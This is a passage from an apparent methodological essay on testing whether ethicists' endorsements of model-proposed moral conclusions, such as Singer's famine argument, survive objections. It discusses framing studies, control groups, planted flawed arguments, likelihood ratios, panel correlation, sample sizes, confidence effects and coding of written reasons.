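Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes of mind from noise, such as the effects of tiredness. Some participants' choices came to depend on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on, while others' choices varied without a clear pattern. But the choices alone don't show why they changed. A participant who stops considering a patient's past crimes may have decided they are irrelevant, or may just want to finish sooner.

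Some changes do make people's views more coherent. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases. They rated the two cases in a pair differently 62 per cent of the time. When they judged the cases again, one at a time, an overall inconsistency score fell by 23 per cent on average. It fell by 38 per cent when they saw both cases on one screen. It fell by 48 per cent when they also reviewed their earlier answers and said whether these were consistent, though the difference between 38 and 48 per cent could be due to chance.

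So an endorser who reverses without reading any objections may have noticed for herself that Singer's conclusion conflicts with something else she believes, rather than been careless. She could still be making a mistake, because people can resolve a conflict by giving up the better belief.

Repetition can affect answers too. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron texted 607 Americans invented headlines about corporate wrongdoing over 15 days. People rated the wrongdoing in headlines they had already seen as slightly less unethical than the wrongdoing in new ones (79.4 against 80.9 out of 100), and thought the repeated headlines were more likely to be true. An endorser who rereads Singer's argument several times might likewise find the claim more plausible and buying luxuries less shocking. Organisers can allow for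 this by having every group reread the argument the same number of times.

### Are philosophers more stable?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong didn't test philosophers, and they acknowledge that experts might do better. The closest evidence comes from experiments that varied how cases were presented to philosophers. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order of hypothetical cases affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's.

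Their follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. One was to switch it onto a side track, where it would kill one person. The other was to push someone into its path or drop him there through a trapdoor. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two actions as equally good or bad when they read the switch case first, compared with 56 per cent when they read it second. Among the other philosophers, the share rose from 42 to 52 per cent, though chance could explain why the specialists shifted more.

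Wording made an even bigger difference. In another question, a disaster was expected to kill several hundred people, and the choice was between saving some of them for certain and gambling on saving all or none. Among philosophers, 32 per cent preferred the gamble when the options were worded as how many people would "be saved", compared with 79 per cent when equivalent options were worded as how many would "die". Neither reflection nor expertise reduced the order or wording effects.

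Some philosophers still hold the *expertise defence*, the view that training makes professionals' reactions to cases more reliable than lay people's, much as it does in law or mathematics. In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini thinks the early experiments failed to refute this view, but doesn't argue that it is true. Most philosophers have met the runaway-boxcar cases before, so we would expect them to repeat their usual answer. Those who were swayed by the order of the cases may never have formed a view, or may know that their view wavers. People in either position wouldn't claim to be relying on a considered judgment, which in Rawls's sense has to be stable. Rini also cites a study in which order affected lay people's confident answers less than their hesitant ones.

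Buckwalter, in *Comment on “How not to test for philosophical expertise”*, replies that this defence depends on empirical claims for which Rini gives no evidence. The 2015 results also count against it, since philosophers who knew such cases well, or who thought their views were already stable, were affected as much as the rest. More recently, Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five framing effects on ethicists and lay people. Overall, framing influenced the ethicists, and not significantly less than the lay people. But when they analysed each scenario separately by a strict standard, only one framing had a significant effect on ethicists, and describing the same outcome as "saving" or "killing" swayed only the lay people. They conclude that the ethicists did have an advantage in some scenarios, but that nobody could have predicted which ones.

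These effects still leave most judgments unchanged. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, subtracts the percentage who give an answer under one framing from the percentage who give it under the other. By that method, the ethics specialists' 26 and 56 per cent mean that about 30 in 100 would have answered differently if the cases had come in the other order. Across the earlier studies, on average about 80 per cent of people would have given the same answer under either framing. That figure is probably a little too high, because people whom the framing pushes in opposite directions cancel out in the subtraction.

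Unlike the cases in these experiments, the conclusion in an objection test is new, so an ethicist has no usual answer to fall back on, and her judgment should be less stable than it is about runaway boxcars. But the conclusion is also often a general claim, and judgments about general claims may be more stable. In the 2015 study, the order of the cases made no detectable difference to whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, the principle that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. This is weak evidence, because the 2012 study had found that order did make a difference.

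If the organisers can run another round, they could act on Rini's point by asking every endorser the question twice before showing anyone an objection. Endorsers who change their answer between the two askings never held a stable view for the objections to test. The organisers should report how many there were, because leaving them out will raise the survival rate.

### Four groups

After the first round, the organisers can randomly divide the endorsers into four groups. Everyone rereads the proposing model's argument, waits the same number of days and answers the original question again. The groups differ only in what else they read.

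- The *asked-again* group reads nothing else.
- The *weak-objections* group reads objections that people who reject the conclusion ranked as poor.
- The *strong-objections* group reads the objections that the same people ranked highest.
- The *further-support* group reads more material in favour of the conclusion.

The weak objections have to look like real ones, with the same length, layout and tone as the strong ones. A weak objection to Singer might be a long argument that many donors give to feel good about themselves. That may be true, but it has no bearing on whether they ought to give. The same editor should prepare all the texts, and endorsers shouldn't know which group they are in.

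The table shows two invented sets of survival rates.

| Group | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Asked again | 88% | 88% |
| Weak objections | 85% | 67% |
| Strong objections | 65% | 65% |
| Further support | 90% | 90% |

In both patterns, 35 per cent of the endorsers who read strong objections reverse, but 12 per cent would have reversed anyway, so the objections account for about 23 percentage points. Nobody can tell which endorsers reversed because of the objections, just as nobody can tell from a drug trial which patients would have recovered without the drug. In pattern A, weak objections make almost no difference, so the endorsers seem to be responding to the quality of the reasons. In pattern B, weak objections cause nearly as many reversals as strong ones, so most of the reversals probably happen because the endorsers were challenged at all.

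The group that reads further support helps to show whether endorsers simply follow the last thing they read. If their confidence rises after more support about as much as it falls after strong objections, that suggests they do, though it is not conclusive, because the extra support may contain good reasons. If many endorsers in this group reverse, reading any second text may be enough to unsettle them.

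Once everyone has answered, the organisers should show the strong objections to the other three groups as well. This is fairer to the endorsers in those groups, who would otherwise have heard only weak objections, or none, to a view they hold. It also provides more data, particularly from the asked-again group, because the organisers can compare each person's answers before and after the strong objections. The endorsers who read weak objections will have practised defending the conclusion, so their later answers are less useful.

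### Planting conclusions

Control groups can show that strong objections change people's minds, but not whether the objections work better against flawed conclusions than sound ones. A skilled critic might persuade a quarter of endorsers to give up any conclusion, sound or flawed. To check for this, organisers can include *planted conclusions*, which they already know to be sound or flawed, and compare how often people keep endorsing each kind. This measures how severe the test is, in Mayo's sense.

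Suppose the organisers plant an argument that contains a deliberate mistake. It concludes that a charity ought to pay for wells before vaccines because wells save more lives for the money, but it compares the cost of a well per person with the cost of vaccination per family. Some ethicists will miss this and endorse the conclusion. The planted argument should then go through the same procedure as the real one. The critics and the objecting model mustn't know that it contains a mistake, because finding the flaw is part of what the organisers are testing. Telling them would make the test look much better than it is.

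The flaw also has to be hard enough to spot that some experts endorse the conclusion. If none do, the study can't test whether endorsers change their minds.

The organisers should tell experts beforehand that some of the arguments may contain deliberate mistakes. This will make the experts more suspicious, but it should do so for every argument, including the real one. At the end, the organisers should explain the mistakes carefully, because people often go on believing a false claim after being told only that it is false.

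### Who decides which moral conclusions are sound?

The wells example is an easier case because its flaw is an arithmetic error. There is no agreed list of true and false moral claims, so if the organisers plant a conclusion they consider morally wrong and an endorser still accepts it, the organisers may be the ones who are mistaken.

The researchers could ask ethicists from rival schools, all from outside the panel, and plant only conclusions they all agree on. But this uses expert agreement to check a test of expert agreement, so it would miss any error the whole profession shares. The agreed conclusions would also tend to be familiar. For example, hardly any ethicist will give up the view that doctors shouldn't lie to patients just because it's convenient for the doctor, whatever she reads, because she believed it long before the test. Planting that view would make the researchers overestimate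 how often people keep a sound conclusion that surprised them.

Conditional claims are a better source of sound conclusions. Philosophers can use logic to settle whether anyone who accepts certain premises must also accept a further claim, even when they disagree about the premises. Some of these results are surprising, and an ethicist who endorses one is right to keep it. For unsound conclusions, organisers can plant arguments with a false factual premise, a miscalculation or a word that changes its meaning between two steps. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the organisers should choose conclusions that have no other support, or plant the claim that the argument proves its conclusion.

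But people admit a false premise much more easily than a mistaken value. An endorser who learns that the wells argument mixed up people and families can reverse without embarrassment, but one who has given too little weight to personal projects may never see that as a mistake. The test will therefore probably catch planted slips more often than real moral errors, and organisers should treat the rate at which it catches planted slips as a best case for real errors.

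The organisers could also learn something without deciding who is right. Demaree-Cotton points out that two inconsistent moral beliefs can't both be true, even though there is no broad consensus about which ones are. The organisers could therefore give half of the experts an argument that buying luxuries is wrong when the money could relieve famine, and the other half an argument that it isn't wrong. If moral claims can be true or false, one half will have read an argument for a false conclusion.

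Suppose 80 per cent of the experts who endorsed one conclusion still accept it after hearing the objections, and 76 per cent of those who endorsed the other still accept that one. The organisers don't need to know which conclusion is true to see that the test did little to separate the two, because experts kept both at similar rates. A big gap would be harder to interpret, because experts might have kept the false conclusion more often, perhaps because it was more popular.

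### The likelihood ratio

Organisers can use these rates to calculate how much a survival should change their opinion. They need three numbers: the probability, before the objections are heard, that the conclusion is sound; the probability that an endorser keeps it if it is sound; and the probability that she keeps it if it is unsound. The first probability should already reflect the expert's endorsement.

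Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possibility after a survival. In these formulas, the vertical bar means "given that".

P(sound | survives) = P(sound) × P(survives | sound) ÷ P(survives)

P(unsound | survives) = P(unsound) × P(survives | unsound) ÷ P(survives)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(survives), which leaves

odds after = odds before × P(survives | sound) ÷ P(survives | unsound).

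The last part, from P(survives | sound) onwards, is the *likelihood ratio*. It is the probability of a survival if the conclusion is sound, divided by the probability of a survival if it isn't. A ratio of 1 means that the survival is no evidence either way about whether the conclusion is sound. For a reversal, the organisers use the two reversal probabilities instead.

In this invented example, experts endorse 1,000 conclusions, of which 30 per cent are sound. After hearing the objections, they keep 85 per cent of the sound conclusions and 70 per cent of the unsound ones. That leaves 255 sound and 490 unsound survivors, so a conclusion that survives has a 34 per cent chance of being sound (255 in 745). The experts give up the other 45 sound and 210 unsound conclusions, so a conclusion they give up has an 18 per cent chance of being sound.

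The second row of the table shows a better test, in which endorsers keep only 35 per cent of the unsound conclusions.

| Kept if sound | Kept if unsound | Likelihood ratio of a survival | Chance it is sound after a survival | Likelihood ratio of a reversal | Chance it is sound after a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 70% | 1.21 | 34% | 0.50 | 18% |
| 85% | 35% | 2.43 | 51% | 0.23 | 9% |

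Sound conclusions survive both tests at the same rate, so the better test is better only because fewer unsound conclusions survive it. Even with that test, if one endorser still accepts a conclusion after hearing the objections, the conclusion is only about as likely to be sound as unsound.

With the weaker test, a reversal lowers the probability by 12 points and a survival raises it by only 4, because survivals are common whether or not the conclusion is sound. The possible changes have to balance out on average. There is a 74.5 per cent chance of ending at 34 per cent and a 25.5 per cent chance of ending at 18 per cent, which averages to the original 30 per cent. Organisers who are nearly certain that an endorser will hold firm can't expect to learn much when she does.

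The 85 per cent is close to the highest rate a test could achieve if endorsers were as changeable as the people in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, 14 per cent of whose ratings crossed the line with no argument. Such noise mainly makes reversals less informative. If a set of objections never talked anyone out of a sound conclusion and left 41 per cent of the unsound ones standing, a reversal would prove that the conclusion was unsound. If 15 per cent of those who would have held firm also reversed at random, the survival rates would fall from 100 and 41 per cent to 85 and 35 per cent. The ratio for a survival would stay the same, but a reversal would no longer prove the conclusion unsound, because it might be random.

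Readers will disagree about the starting figure of 30 per cent. If a reader gave a conclusion only a 5 per cent chance of being sound, its survival in the better test would raise that to about 11 per cent. So it seems best to publish the likelihood ratio, with the evidence behind each rate, and let readers apply it to their own starting figure.

### Twenty experts can count as two

Multiplying the ratios together for a whole panel can overstate the evidence. If 17 of 20 endorsers hold firm in the better test, multiplying the ratios for the 17 survivals and 3 reversals gives a combined ratio of about 44,000 to 1 in favour of the conclusion, which would raise a starting probability of 30 per cent to near certainty.

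The multiplication is valid only if the experts' answers are independent once we know whether the conclusion is sound, and they won't be. Most of the experts will have similar training, and all of them will have read the same argument and objections. If the critics missed the flaw in the argument, no endorser will hear about it, and 20 endorsers may keep accepting a mistaken conclusion for the same reason.

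A standard formula shows how much this matters. If each pair of *n* answers has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. The panel's average is therefore only as precise as one from this many independent experts:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For 20 experts and a correlation of 0.5, this is 20 ÷ 10.5, or about 1.9. Recruiting more experts barely helps, because no panel size can raise the result above 1 ÷ ρ, which here is 2. With a correlation of 0.1, the same 20 experts would count as about 7.

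One rough correction is to treat the panel as 1.9 independent experts who split in the same proportions. The likelihood ratio then falls from 44,000 to about 2.8, which raises the probability from 30 per cent to 54 per cent. That is only slightly more than a single expert's survival would justify.

Organisers can't work out the correlation from one conclusion. If 17 of 20 experts keep it, their agreement could be due to its merits or to something they all overlooked. Organisers therefore need several planted conclusions of the same kind. The correlation is high if panels tend to keep some flawed conclusions almost unanimously and abandon others almost unanimously, and low if every panel splits in about the same way.

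The formula also suggests spending the money on dividing the endorsers among separate teams of critics, so that an objection one team misses doesn't affect everyone, and on recruiting endorsers from rival schools of ethics. Ten more endorsers with the same training, reading the same three objections, would add very little.

### How many endorsers are enough?

The four groups also need more people than most organisers can find. Suppose 80 per cent of endorsers still accept the conclusion after weak objections and 65 per cent after strong ones, with 50 experts in each group. The difference is 15 points. Its standard error is the square root of (0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 50) + (0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 50), which is about 0.088, or 8.8 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −2 to 32 points, so the strong objections could have had no effect or a very large one.

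As with the comparison of one-sided and two-sided texts, detecting a 15-point difference reliably would take well over 100 endorsers per group. For their 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman wrote to philosophers at departments across the United States and got answers from 104 professors who specialised in ethics. If 30 per cent of a sample that size endorsed a conclusion, there would be about 31 endorsers, or eight per group, and the interval would extend 43 points in each direction.

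An objection test also takes far more work than a short questionnaire, and people will drop out. Keswani and colleagues recruited 1,410 paid participants, of whom only 132 gave valid answers in all five sessions. Endorsers who have begun to doubt the conclusion may be the least willing to come back. If 9 of 12 endorsers still accept the conclusion, one reverses and two drop out, the organisers should report a survival rate of between 75 and 92 per cent, depending on what the missing two would have answered, rather than the 90 per cent found among the ten who remained.

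Each expert could judge four conclusions and be in a different group for each, as in McGuire's experiment with four health beliefs. With 31 endorsers per conclusion, each group would then have about 31 answers, and the interval would shrink to roughly 22 points either way, or somewhat wider because the same people answer several times. Organisers who can test only one conclusion should probably keep just the asked-again and strong-objections groups, although they couldn't then tell whether good reasons or pressure changed experts' minds.

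A small sample also makes the likelihood ratio uncertain. If 7 of 20 endorsers keep a planted flawed conclusion, the estimated rate is 35 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 57 per cent. Even if we treat the 85 per cent rate for sound conclusions as known, a survival would raise a 30 per cent chance that a conclusion is sound to somewhere between 39 and 67 per cent. Correlated answers would widen that range.

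## Reading one expert's answer: confidence, reasons and what lasts

When a panel has only a dozen endorsers, the organisers need to learn as much as they can from each one, and recording only whether each still agrees leaves out a lot. An ethicist may keep Singer's conclusion because she has found a mistake in the demandingness objection, or because she only skimmed it. She may give the conclusion up because she now rejects a premise, or because a page of criticism made her nervous. Confidence ratings and written reasons help distinguish these cases, though both are easy to misread.

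### Surer after an objection

*Attitude certainty* is how sure a person is of a view. Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty found in 2002 that resisting an argument can change how certain someone is without changing their view. *Resisting Persuasion and Attitude Certainty* (2004) describes the experiments. Undergraduates heard that their university might require them to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate, an idea students tend to dislike. They read a case for the exam and wrote arguments against it. These students all read the same case, but the researchers told some that it contained the strongest arguments the university could find and told others that the arguments were weak. A control group read something unrelated.

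| What the students read | Average opinion of the exam | Average certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated article | 4.82 | 5.10 |
| Case for the exam, described as weak | 4.91 | 4.33 |
| Same case, described as strong | 5.03 | 6.16 |

The small differences in opinion could be due to chance, so both groups had resisted the message. But students who thought it was strong were clearly surer of their view than the other two groups, even though the researchers found no difference in the number, quality or focus of the counterarguments. In another experiment, students read a second message with new arguments about 15 minutes after the first. Those who had resisted a supposedly strong message barely changed their opinions, while the others became more favourable to the exam.

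Tormala and Petty think people reason that a strong argument would have changed their minds if they had been wrong. This inference is sensible and close to Mill's, but here it relied on a label the researchers had made up. In later experiments, certainty rose only when the message came from an expert, and mainly among people who were thinking carefully. Both conditions would often hold when ethicists read a colleague's objection.

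Organisers who call the objections "the strongest available" may raise endorsers' confidence regardless of how good the objections are. If the label is accurate, an endorser can reasonably become somewhat more confident, because she has learned that a serious search found no objection that convinces her. But the organisers already know how hard they searched, so they would be counting the search twice if they treated her extra confidence as further evidence for the conclusion.

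A heading like "Three objections to the argument" avoids this. After the endorser has answered, the organisers can ask her how strong she found each objection. If she is more confident than before but calls all three weak, something other than the inference Tormala and Petty describe has probably raised her confidence.

An endorser's confidence could also rise for other reasons. In *Consumer Conviction and Commitment*, Rucker, Tormala and colleagues (2014) review research in which people grew more confident as they had more information, even when it didn't make them more accurate. In one study, people were surer of their opinion of a mountain bike when an advertisement suggested that its author had considered both good and bad points. In another, mentally tired people believed they had read a toothpaste advertisement more thoroughly than others did, and were surer of their opinion of it.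 An endorser in the second round has read more and heard both sides, and may well be tired. A rise in confidence from 80 to 90 per cent is therefore weak evidence, unless confidence rises less among endorsers who read poor objections under the same heading.

High certainty doesn't always make a view harder to change. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) proposes that certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude already has. So an expert who accepts the conclusion but is certain that there is much to be said on both sides could remain quite easy to persuade.

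### When the defence goes badly

People can also keep a view but become less sure of it. In a later experiment, Tormala and Petty again had students argue against the exam, then told each student that a computer had compared their counterarguments with other students' and rated them strong or weak. The ratings were random. Neither group changed its opinion, but the students who heard that their counterarguments were weak became less certain.

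If an expert keeps Singer's conclusion but her confidence in it drops from 80 to 65 per cent, she may have recognised that the objection has some force, or she may just be unhappy with the reply she wrote. A modest philosopher's confidence could drop further than a vain one's even if they wrote the same reply. The organisers can distinguish these explanations by asking her to rate the objection and her reply separately.

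In research published in 2004, Derek Rucker and Petty studied people who tried to rebut a message and failed because it was too compelling. These people ended up surer of their new opinion than people who had changed their minds by the same amount while thinking about the message more neutrally. They seem to have taken their failure as a sign of how strong the other side was.

An endorser who reverses after a long struggle may reason in the same way, and she would be partly right, because she looked hard for a fault in the objection and didn't find one. But how much that tells us depends on how good she is at finding faults, and an ethicist with three days to think may miss a reply that someone else finds in three weeks. So a reversal that ends at 10 per cent confidence in the conclusion isn't necessarily better evidence than one that ends at 40 per cent.

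These effects create a problem for Mill's requirement that people should be able to answer the other side. If the organisers ask every endorser to rebut the objections, those who think they succeeded may become surer of the conclusion, and those who think they failed may become surer that it is wrong. The organisers should therefore give everyone the same instructions. They could ask "What do you make of this objection?", so that experts can offer a rebuttal but don't have to.

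### Rebutting an objection or repeating the case

Endorsers can defend a conclusion by refuting the objection or by repeating what they like about the conclusion. Blankenship, Machacek and Standefer (2023), in *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion*, tested whether it matters which of these two things people think they have done. In the first experiment, 241 students who favoured drug tests for welfare recipients read three arguments against the tests, which the researchers described as either strong or weak. The students wrote down their thoughts. Regardless of what they had written, a computer then told some of them that they had refuted the message very well, and others that they had given their own opinion a great deal of support. A second experiment, with 287 students, used a proposal that students either work for their university while enrolled or pay higher tuition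 fees.

| What the computer told them | Certainty after "weak" arguments | Certainty after "strong" arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Drug tests: you refuted the message | 6.12 | 7.00 |
| Drug tests: you supported your own view | 6.66 | 6.53 |
| University service: you refuted the message | 6.38 | 6.93 |
| University service: you supported your own view | 6.62 | 6.58 |

The supposed strength of the arguments affected how certain students were if they thought they had refuted those arguments, but made little difference if they thought they had supported their own view. If endorsers are similar, we will learn little from the confidence of someone who merely repeats Singer's case about how good she thinks the objection was.

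The experiments compared what people believed about their thoughts, not what they had written, so they can't show that refuting an objection produces better judgments than repeating one's case. Some questions on the certainty scale asked how sure people were that they knew what their own view was, and others asked how sure they were that it was the right view to have. In the second experiment, the difference seemed to come from the first kind of question, though Blankenship and colleagues call this finding tentative. In an objection test, experts give the probability that the conclusion is correct, which is closer to the second kind and may be less affected.

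Repeating one's case can still help a person resist an objection. Blankenship and colleagues explain that thoughts supporting her own view can reinforce it even if they don't refute anything in the message. Cameron, Jacks and O'Brien (2002) had already examined this strategy in *An Experimental Examination of Strategies for Resisting Persuasion*, along with four others, including arguing back and simply asserting confidence. An endorser could therefore keep her view for reasons unrelated to the objection.

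### A scheme for coding the reasons

The organisers can record this by asking for a short written explanation after the second rating and sorting the explanations into categories. Psychologists already study how people resist persuasion, and Valli and Nai (2022) describe cognitive, affective and behavioural strategies. An objection test needs categories that indicate what each answer is evidence for. The examples below all respond to the demandingness objection.

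| Endorsers who keep the conclusion | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the objection | "A duty doesn't lapse because there is a second child in the pond." | The conclusion, if the answer is good |
| Accepts a cost | "It does ask for nearly everything. I think morality does." | That people with her values can consistently hold the conclusion |
| Narrows the conclusion | "It's wrong, at least for millionaires." | A weaker claim than the one on the form |
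| Restates the original case | "The refugee matters as much as the child." | Little beyond her first endorsement |
| Ignores the objection | "I remain convinced." | Nothing new |

| Endorsers who give it up | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Names a premise now rejected | "Step 2 is false, because it ignores what I have already given." | A specific doubt about the argument, which others can check |
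| Defers to the objector | "This critic knows the subject better than I do." | Doubt about the conclusion, if the critic is reliable |
| Cites general doubt | "I don't think anyone can know such things." | That her first endorsement was shaky |
| Gives no reason | "On reflection, no." | Little, since some people change their answers anyway |

Under the scoring rules described earlier, an endorser who narrows the claim by replacing the fixed sentence with a weaker one counts as having reversed. But some people will tick "yes" to the original sentence and then defend only a weaker claim. The organisers should show them the original sentence again and ask whether they accept it as written.

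Accepting an unwelcome consequence of the conclusion is a respectable response, and it is how Singer responds to this objection. It is less persuasive to outsiders than a direct answer, because it gives someone who finds the consequence unacceptable no reason to change her mind. This category also includes an endorser who admits that she has no reply but explains why she trusts the drowning-child case more than the objection, since she has at least compared the two.

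Deferring to a specialist is often sensible, but people often accept advice without weighing the reasons. If ten endorsers defer to the same critic, an organiser who counts them as ten separate judgments is counting the critic's opinion ten times. General doubt about moral knowledge isn't a doubt about Singer's conclusion in particular.

Two people should code each explanation without knowing which objections the endorser read or how confident she is. If an explanation fits several categories, they can record them all and use the most informative as the main code. A language model could do a first pass. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used a model to label written responses and required an exact quotation for each label, so that a person could check it. The paper also told the model not to infer anything about a participant's existing views from a bare statement that her attitude hadn't changed.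 The same rule would be good here, because a coder who knows the literature will be tempted to fill in a reason the endorser never gave.

An expert's stated reason may not be the real one, since philosophers are practised at producing reasons and some will write a plausible paragraph to justify an answer they gave on instinct. The premise ratings from the first round offer a partial check. If an endorser says she now rejects step 2 but rates it at 75 per cent both before and after the objections, the organisers can ask her about the mismatch.

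### Two invented answers

The first ethicist keeps Singer's conclusion, and her confidence rises from 80 to 90 per cent. She writes:

"I've thought about this carefully and I'm more convinced than before. We would all condemn a man who let a child drown to save his suit. Someone who buys a suit he doesn't need instead of feeding a starving child does the same thing at a greater distance. Distance can't make a moral difference."

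The objection was that Singer's principle demands too much, but her answer is about distance. It is clear and forceful, and it would impress anyone who hadn't read the objection, but the coders should record that it restates the original case. Her added confidence may come from having read more or from believing she has answered a strong objection. The organisers have learned very little about whether the demandingness objection succeeds.

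The second ethicist drops from 80 to 45 per cent and changes her answer to "undecided". She writes:

"I accepted step 2 because it is obviously right about one child. But it applies again after every rescue, so I'd have to keep giving until I was almost as poor as the people I was helping. I now think that what a person has already given up affects what she can be required to give next, and step 2 leaves that out."

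She names a premise she now rejects and says why, so others can examine her reason. Singer's defenders can obviously reply that the next child will still die without help, regardless of how much the donor gave last year.

Her reason also supports less than her answer suggests. If past sacrifices limit what morality can demand, people who have given a great deal may keep what they have left. But most affluent people have given little, so by her new principle it could still be wrong for them to buy luxuries. Perhaps she should have kept most of the conclusion and dropped only the strong principle behind it. The organisers could ask her about someone who has never given anything. If she says he acts wrongly when he buys a luxury, they should record a partial retreat as well as the reversal.

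### Having outsiders judge the replies

The coders can tell that an endorser has answered an objection, but not whether her answer is any good. The organisers need ethicists who weren't on the panel to judge that. These judges should see each objection with a reply to it, and shouldn't know who wrote the reply or whether a person or a model did.

Judges tend to prefer arguments for their own side, so each reply needs at least one judge who accepts the conclusion and one who rejects it. A reply is most impressive when a judge who rejects the conclusion concedes that it defeats the objection. Likewise, an expert's reason for abandoning the conclusion is most impressive when a judge who accepts the conclusion concedes that the reason is good. If a judge who accepts Singer's conclusion admits that the second ethicist has found a real gap in step 2, the organisers should take that seriously even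 if no other endorser noticed it.

The organisers can check the judges by mixing in a few replies that answer a different objection, such as the first ethicist's paragraph about distance. A judge who rates that paragraph as a good answer to the demandingness objection is probably responding to the prose.

### Asking again weeks later

Some of the change in endorsers' answers straight after they read an objection will fade. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats felt warmer towards Republicans after five minutes with a chatbot that discussed how Republicans think about environmental policy, but most of the effect had gone a week later. Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect on attitudes five to ten months after the conversations. The changes in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral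 values* hadn't faded after two weeks, when the study ended.

There is some reason to trust the answers that last. Petty (2020), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model*, summarises research in which opinions that people formed or changed through careful thought lasted longer, and stood up better to later attack, than opinions they had thought about less. In one of the experiments, from 1984, students considered a proposal to raise tuition fees. Those who thought their own university might raise its fees judged the arguments on their merits, while those who thought the proposal concerned a distant university mostly seemed to go by how many arguments there were. If an expert changes their answer after hearing three objections at once but has returned to it six weeks later, they may have been responding to the number of objections rather than their merits.

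But an answer can last without being right. People often keep believing something after the evidence for it has been discredited, and a carefully reasoned mistake may last longer than a careless one. The follow-up is therefore better at identifying answers that experts never firmly held than at showing that the others are right.

The comparison group has to answer again too, because its beliefs can also change. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reports a study in which some people talked to an AI system that tried to correct a misconception and others had a neutral conversation with one. By the two-month follow-up, the gap between the groups had shrunk by about 16 points. Belief in the misconception had risen by only about 6 points among those who heard the correction and had fallen by almost 10 among those who hadn't, so the correction wearing off could explain only part of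 the change. People who drop out can distort such figures. When the researchers assumed that missing members of the neutral group still held the misconception more strongly, that group's share of the change became smaller.

For an objection test, this means withholding the strong objections from the asked-again group until after the follow-up, not just until the end of the second round. If that group heard them sooner and the difference between the groups then shrank, nobody could tell whether reversals had worn off or the asked-again group had started to doubt the conclusion too. The drawback is that these endorsers wait longer to hear the other side, and some may leave before they do.

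Six weeks would be a reasonable delay. The organisers could ask the original question first, then ask endorsers to say from memory what the main objection was. Someone who still rejects the conclusion and can explain why has probably made the objection part of her own thinking. If she has forgotten the objection, the organisers can't learn much about it from her answer, though her view may still be reasonable, since people forget the evidence for many things they are right about.

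### Showing people who reversed the best reply

After the follow-up, if an endorser has reversed her judgement, the organisers can show her the best reply to the reason she gave. The reply may come from the proposing model, from Singer's published defenders or from another endorser whose answer the judges rated highly. The second ethicist, for example, would read that the next child's need doesn't depend on what the donor has already done.

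If she returns to the conclusion and can say what persuaded her, she probably reversed because of a gap in her knowledge that the reply filled. If she still rejects the conclusion and can say what is wrong with the reply, the case against step 2 is stronger, because it has survived an objection. She may also return without giving a reason. People who are persuaded by whatever they read last will do that every time, so it would be useful to send a weak reply first to a randomly chosen half of the experts who reversed, since those who return after reading it weren't following the argument very closely.

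Showing replies only to experts who gave up the conclusion would be unfair to the critics, because it could only raise acceptance. Experts who kept the conclusion should also read the best response to their reasons. The organisers would point out to the first ethicist that she hasn't addressed demandingness, and ask what she thinks of it. Her answer would be more informative than the fact that she kept the conclusion the first time.

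### Should a reasoned reversal count for more?

If one endorser gives a good reason for keeping the conclusion and another gives an equally thoughtful reason for dropping it, the second answer arguably deserves more weight. One false premise is enough to ruin an argument, so a good answer to one objection still leaves the argument exposed to the others. The endorser who reversed also had to admit that she had been wrong, which most people dislike. And because most endorsers hold firm whatever they read, a decision to keep the conclusion usually has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and so gives the organisers less information than a reversal.

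There are also reasons to give a reversal less weight. It mainly counts against the argument, and the conclusion may have other support. The critics can polish an objection for weeks, while the endorser has to find her own reply in days. Dropping a surprising conclusion is also often the comfortable choice. An ethicist who gives up Singer's conclusion agrees with most of her colleagues again and can keep money she thought she should give away. Even if admitting a mistake is a reason to trust her, we should be cautious because she gains from it. A test that gave extra weight to every thoughtful return to common opinion would put moral reformers at a disadvantage.

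The last point seems right about conclusions that would require something of the person judging them, but it doesn't apply to every surprising conclusion. For example, an ethicist normally gains nothing by giving up a surprising conclusion about how hospitals should allocate kidneys.

It seems best to give a reasoned reversal more weight against the argument at first than a survival gets in its favor, and then adjust that weight according to how well the reason holds up. If the outside judges think the second ethicist is right about step 2, and nobody can repair the step, it hardly matters that she was the only one of 12 to reverse, because the other 11 accepted an argument with a false premise. If the best reply brings her back, or the judges find that she misread the principle, her reversal should count for no more than a survival does. Similarly, if an endorser finds a decisive answer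 to the demandingness objection, others can rely on that answer without relying on her once they have checked it.

The organisers should therefore treat the best reasons on each side as new material. For example, they can send the second ethicist's doubt about step 2 as a fourth objection to the endorsers who still accept the conclusion, and see whether any of them can answer it.
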